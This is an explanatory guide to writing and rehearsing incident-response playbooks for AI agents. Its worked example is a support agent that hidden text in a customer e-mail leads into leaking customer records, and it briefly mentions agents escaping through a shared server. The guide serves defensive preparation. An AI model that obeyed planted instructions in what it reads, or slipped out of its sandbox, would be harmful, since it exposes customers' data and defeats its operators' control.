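An emergency number is useful only if the analyst on the night shift knows when to call it and what to do in the meantime. A playbook explains this by listing the steps, decisions and roles for one kind of incident. Playbooks are quick to draft, but many drafts are too vague to use, and a rehearsal is an easy way to check for this.

### What a usable playbook contains

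In *How Ready is Your Ready?* (2022), Stevens, Votipka and colleagues asked 12 security professionals to write two playbooks each, one for password guessing and one for stolen logins. Writing a playbook took an average of 33 minutes with one guide and 42 with another. Outside experts judged 11 of the 24 playbooks not detailed enough for real use. Many lacked necessary checks, precise instructions or the names and numbers of people to call.

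| Part | What to write | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The exact alert, with a picture of it | A label such as "data leak" that nobody can match to a screen |
| First checks | One or two questions that separate a real incident from a false alarm, with a time limit | An open-ended investigation before anyone acts |
| Decisions | The question, who decides, by when, and what happens if they don't | "Escalate as appropriate" |
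| Actions | The exact button or command, and the person or software that uses it | "Isolate the agent" |
| Evidence | What to copy, and before which step | A reminder at the end, after the clean-up |
| Exit conditions | What must be true before the team closes the incident or moves to another playbook | None, so the response fades out |

The researchers introduced two of the best playbooks at a working security centre and ran three surprise drills. In the first, a junior technician overlooked the alert at least 19 times over 14 days. The technician had the playbook but didn't know what the alert looked like on a new dashboard, so a picture of it might have helped more than additional written instructions.

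Security teams are better off making some decisions before an incident. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) lists nine topics for a response policy, including whether to watch a system or step in. Watching a leaking agent may reveal more about the attacker, but more records leak every minute, so a playbook for leaks should require the analyst to stop the agent.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's playbooks and the CACAO format

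CoSAI wants each playbook to cover the incident type, detection, severity, containment, recovery and communication, including pre-approved message templates. Its sample playbooks use CACAO, a format that both people and software can read. The standards body OASIS published the current version in November 2023.

According to OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, a playbook is a set of linked steps. An action step contains commands and identifies the person or program that carries them out. A person might disconnect a machine in one step, and software might send a command to a firewall in the next. Each step can have an owner, a time limit and separate next steps for success and failure. For example, if a service doesn't respond within a minute, the software can move on to the failure step. Steps can also run at the same time, repeat, or start another playbook.

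CACAO defines eight types of playbook. These are examples of each for a support agent that leaks customer records.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Detection | Search sent mail for account data going to unknown addresses |
| Investigation | Find what the agent read before its first bad message |
| Mitigation | Block its mail and revoke its tokens |
| Remediation | Remove the hostile text and bring the agent back |
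| Notification | Tell customers and the data protection authority |
| Prevention | Limit the mail token to customers' registered addresses |
| Attack | Send a fake hostile e-mail to a test copy of the agent |
| Engagement | Plant decoy records to learn who uses them |

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has a library of six sample playbooks. They cover poisoned training data, prompt injection, two attacks on an agent's memory, misleading labels on documents an AI system searches, and stolen cloud credentials. The playbooks need work before a team can use them, although CoSAI's announcement called them "immediately usable". Five use a "decision" step that CACAO 2.0 does not define, so software that follows the standard can't be expected to run them. The other one leaves out the required field for who or what carries out each action, and it ends once someone has confirmed the poisoning, with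 no step to contain it. OASIS warns that most shared playbooks need changes before another organisation can use them.

The prompt injection sample has a more serious gap, because it takes the agent offline only if the hostile text is in the agent's own configuration. If the text came from a retrieved document, which is the closest match to an e-mail, the playbook filters the document and alerts the SOC, so an agent that had already read the e-mail could keep sending records. None of the six samples sets a time limit or includes steps for when an action fails.

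Even a correctly written playbook can fail when software runs it. COSSAS's *Executable playbooks* describes SOARCA, a program that runs CACAO playbooks and fills in details such as a machine's address just before each step. If nobody has defined a detail, SOARCA leaves the placeholder in the command. It might then send a command to revoke the support agent's token with a placeholder instead of the account name.

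### A full playbook for a leaking support agent

Suppose a broadband company's support agent reads customers' e-mails, looks up their accounts and replies. Hidden text in one e-mail instructs the agent to send customer records to an outside address, and it begins sending eight a minute. The incident is high severity, and the agent's inventory entry is marked "stop".

The trigger is an alert that the agent has sent account data to an unfamiliar address. Times are counted from that alert. The company's own copy would list a name, a deputy and a phone number for every role.

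| Time | Person | Step | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 min | SOC analyst on duty | Check whether the recipient is the customer whose record the agent sent. If so, close the alert as false. | No clear answer in two minutes: treat the alert as real |
| 2 min | Response software, started by the analyst | Pause the agent, block its mail tool, revoke its access and refresh tokens, and turn off automatic clean-up | No confirmation after one minute: the analyst blocks the agent's account at the mail server and customer database by hand |
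| 4 min | Analyst | Hold the agent's unsent mail without deleting it | The mail administrator on call blocks the outside address for the whole company |
| 5 min | Analyst | Call the agent owner and incident commander | Call their deputies, and carry on with containment |
| 7 min | Analyst | Watch the mail and database logs for two minutes to confirm that the agent has stopped | Cut the machine's network access and suspend it |
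| By 15 min | Incident commander | Decide whether to stop other agents that read the same mailbox | No decision by 20 minutes: the analyst stops them |
| By 30 min | Incident commander | Ask the outside address's mail provider to lock the account and keep its contents | No reply within an hour: ask the police to contact the provider |
| By 45 min | Incident responder | Copy the machine's working memory, the agent's notes and task records, and every e-mail it read that day | Use the central log store and write down what is missing |
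| By 60 min | Agent owner | Move customers' questions to staff | Too few staff: answer only urgent cases and put a notice on the website |
| By 2 hours | Incident responder | Find and quarantine the hostile e-mail, then search other mailboxes and the agent's notes for the same text | No hostile text found: add the steps for an incident without an attacker and keep searching |
| By 4 hours | Legal officer on call | Decide whom to notify, using the responder's count of affected customers | Count uncertain: assume the agent sent every record its token could reach |
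| Before restart | Owner and commander | Sign that the team has met the exit conditions | Either refuses: the agent stays off |

The team can close the incident once it has removed the hostile text and replaced every credential the agent could have read, the repaired agent has passed its restart tests, legal staff have sent each required notice, and engineers have added the hostile e-mail to the tests that every new version must pass. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this last step.

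The one-minute limit on the software step greatly reduces the number of records lost when that step fails. Suppose the alert arrives three minutes after the first bad message. If the software works immediately, the agent will have been sending for five minutes and 40 records will have left. If it fails, the analyst waits one minute and spends two more blocking the accounts by hand, and the total rises to 64. Without the limit, if the analyst waited ten minutes for a confirmation, the total would be 136.

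### If there is no attacker

The first hour stays almost the same, because the analyst stops the agent before knowing the cause. The investigation then focuses on the model, its settings and anything the agent left behind. The commander considers stopping every agent that runs on the same model version and asks the supplier whether other customers have seen the behaviour. The recipient may be an innocent stranger, so the company can ask them to delete the records and confirm it in writing. If the agent acted without instruction, a specialist in the model must give an opinion before the restart.

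All six CoSAI samples cover attacks, although accidents may be more common. Brennen reports that 95 per cent of 169 AI incidents analysed in 2021 involved no attacker. Those incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before agents were in wide use, and come from media reports, so the share for agents today could be quite different.

The playbook's trigger should describe something an analyst can see, such as an agent still sending mail after someone has paused it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that people still disagree about what counts as loss of control, and an analyst can't be expected to settle that during an alert.

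### One general playbook or many specific ones

An organisation with 20 agents and four kinds of incident could write 80 playbooks, one for each agent and kind of incident. Reviewing each one for half an hour every quarter would take 160 hours a year, and analysts would have to find the right one under pressure. The technician who missed the alerts in Stevens and colleagues' drill had only two playbooks, but still lost time reading both to work out which applied.

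A single general playbook avoids that problem but can't include the exact commands for every agent. In the same drill, an experienced responder had to search the web for commands the playbook left out.

A reasonable compromise is one general playbook for the first 15 minutes, when the analyst often can't tell what kind of incident it is. A one-page card for each agent lists the names, buttons and commands. Once the team has a diagnosis, it switches to a short playbook for that kind of incident. With 20 agents and four kinds of incident, that makes 25 short documents instead of 80 long ones. Brennen similarly recommends writing a short-term containment plan for every AI system before launch, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks.

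Victims of someone else's agent need a separate general playbook because they cannot switch the agent off. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Organisations that run AI systems may need to disable applications or work with the provider, while targets of AI-enabled attacks may need guidance on detecting the attack, identifying the attacker and working with the police.

Playbooks can also be too rigid. Johansen argues in *Preparing IR for AI Incidents*, a set of slides for security staff, that detailed workflows are becoming a hindrance. The argument is more convincing for the investigation than for the first few minutes, when responders have little time to improvise. The commander should be free to depart from the playbook, as long as someone records the reason.

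### Discussion exercises

In a discussion exercise, often called a tabletop, people talk through an invented incident without touching any systems. A facilitator reveals events one at a time and asks each person what they would do. For the support agent, the facilitator might announce after ten minutes that the commander's phone is off, and later that the agent saved the hostile instruction as a note that another agent has read. The group might then discover that two people each thought the other would call the mail provider.

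In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, runs a 60-minute role-play called HAIWIRE. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting deepfakes while officials are relying on it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. The players must decide what to do with a faulty system that officials still need. Because the scenario involves no intruder, the exercise suits teams that have only practised responding to hackers. Brennen's slides describe the exercise but give no results.

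In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held a four-hour exercise with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. It helped the agency and the companies learn whom to contact on each side, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). A second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Knowing whom to contact is useful, but neither account gives evidence of faster response.

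*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a national crisis exercise that ran the same scenario four times, with participants playing the US president's senior security advisers. A small company could start with the free AI-themed expansion of the card game Backdoors and Breaches, described in SeaGL's *Learn practical skills TODAY to prepare for AI Incident Response* (2025).

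CoSAI recommends a discussion exercise every quarter, with a different scenario each time. Johansen suggests finding scenarios through a premortem, a one-hour meeting in which staff imagine that an incident has gone badly and work out how the plan failed. They rank the failures by likely impact, fix what they can and use the same scenarios in later exercises.

### A live drill with a real agent

Because a discussion can't show whether the stop button works, a team can try it safely on a copy of the support agent in a test environment.

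1. Create invented customers and tokens that work only in the test environment. Set the test mail server to deliver only to a test mailbox.
2. Check the separation before starting the agent. From its machine, try to reach the real mail server, the real customer database and the open internet. Every attempt should fail, and the only way out should be a monitored connection to the model supplier. Shared servers need checking too, since OpenAI's agents escaped through one.
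3. Choose a day with full staffing. Give one senior person the list of planned events and a separate switch that turns off the whole environment. Set a limit of one hour.
4. Send the agent a fake hostile e-mail. If the model ignores it, use a script to send invented records from the agent's account.
5. Have the analyst on duty follow the playbook. Make one step fail on purpose, for example by holding back the confirmation that the tokens are dead.
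6. Take the time of the last action from the mail and database logs, then look for sub-agents, scheduled jobs and queued messages.
7. Delete the environment, revoke its tokens and check that the real agent is running normally.

Stevens and colleagues used some helpful safeguards in their drills. Staff learned that the attack was an exercise as soon as they detected it, and all later messages about it began with the word "EXERCISE". These measures reduce the risk that someone calls the police or shuts down a real service. Managers also agreed to keep the results out of performance reviews.

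The stop switch in the test environment may differ from the real one, so the team should also pause the real agent for five minutes at a quiet time and confirm from the logs that it stopped. At £250 an hour, the figure used earlier for the invoice agent, the pause costs about £21.

### Measures of readiness

Drills and real incidents can supply five measures, and each can give a false impression.

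| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first harmful action until a person recognises the problem | It leaves out incidents nobody has noticed |
| Time to reach a decider | From the alert until someone with authority makes a decision | A quick answer is no use if the person can't log in, and daytime drills say little about nights |
| Time to full stop | From the alert to the last action by the agent or anything it started | The console may say "paused" while a queue keeps sending |
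| Time to restore | From the stop until the service works normally and safely | A target rewards early restarts |
| Share of agents with a tested stop | Agents stopped successfully in the past quarter, divided by all agents | Unregistered agents are missing, and a harmless agent counts as much as one that moves money |

In the first drill by Stevens and colleagues, two experienced responders detected the attack after 10 and 12 minutes, and the junior technician after 14 days. The three separate times are more informative than the median of 12 minutes or the mean of more than four and a half days, because the technician could have been alone on duty.

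A short time to restore doesn't show that a repair will last. OpenAI's first repair in July was quick but held for less than two days. A team should restart the clock if the same fault returns within, say, 30 days.

The share of tested agents depends on how complete the inventory is. If a company has tested 45 of its 50 registered agents, the share is 90 per cent. If a search then finds 25 more agents, all untested, the share falls to 60 per cent. It helps to report separately on agents that can send money or personal data.

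Even after 12 drills without a failed stop, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Johansen recommends reviewing the plan quarterly to check whether anyone has used it in the past 90 days and whether new AI tools have appeared. These checks can reveal an outdated plan even when the five measures look good.

### Do playbooks and drills improve response?

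The drills by Stevens and colleagues come closest to a direct test, and the results are mixed. Both experienced responders finished the first drill within an hour of detecting the attack. They said the playbook guided them to the right actions but credited mostly their own experience, and one said the playbook eventually slowed them down. In the second drill, the junior technician missed the alert again, and the researchers ended the exercise after 11 days.

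Junior staff did better in the third drill, after the organisation had revised its playbooks and the arrangements around them. One of the two had taken part in both earlier drills, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but the other had joined only days before. The results are encouraging, but only five people took part in the three drills, no group worked without a playbook, and several things changed at once.

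Other research also comes from ordinary cyber incidents. *SoK* (Biege, Brockhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews 105 studies of what influences incident response, but the studies run only to mid-2024. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and Horák, 2026) draws 24 lessons from 25 exercises with 743 participants in university courses and extracurricular events. It is a good guide to running exercises for large groups, but doesn't show that participants later handled real incidents better. *AI Security Priorities* ranks AI incident frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, but the ranking is a judgement about where to spend effort and doesn't measure whether they speed up response. None of these sources compares agent incidents handled with a playbook to those handled without one.

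Some of the lessons probably carry over, since people need to recognise the alert and know whom to call whether the cause is a stolen password or an AI agent. The results on speed are less likely to transfer. Stevens and colleagues counted any response under 140 minutes as a success because many intruders took roughly that long to spread, but the support agent would send 1,120 customer records in that time.

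A security team can gather some evidence on whether its playbook helps by giving two shifts the same drill, one with the playbook and one without, then swapping them for a second scenario. With so few drills, only a large difference in results would mean much, but the team would also see which steps people skipped and where they got stuck.
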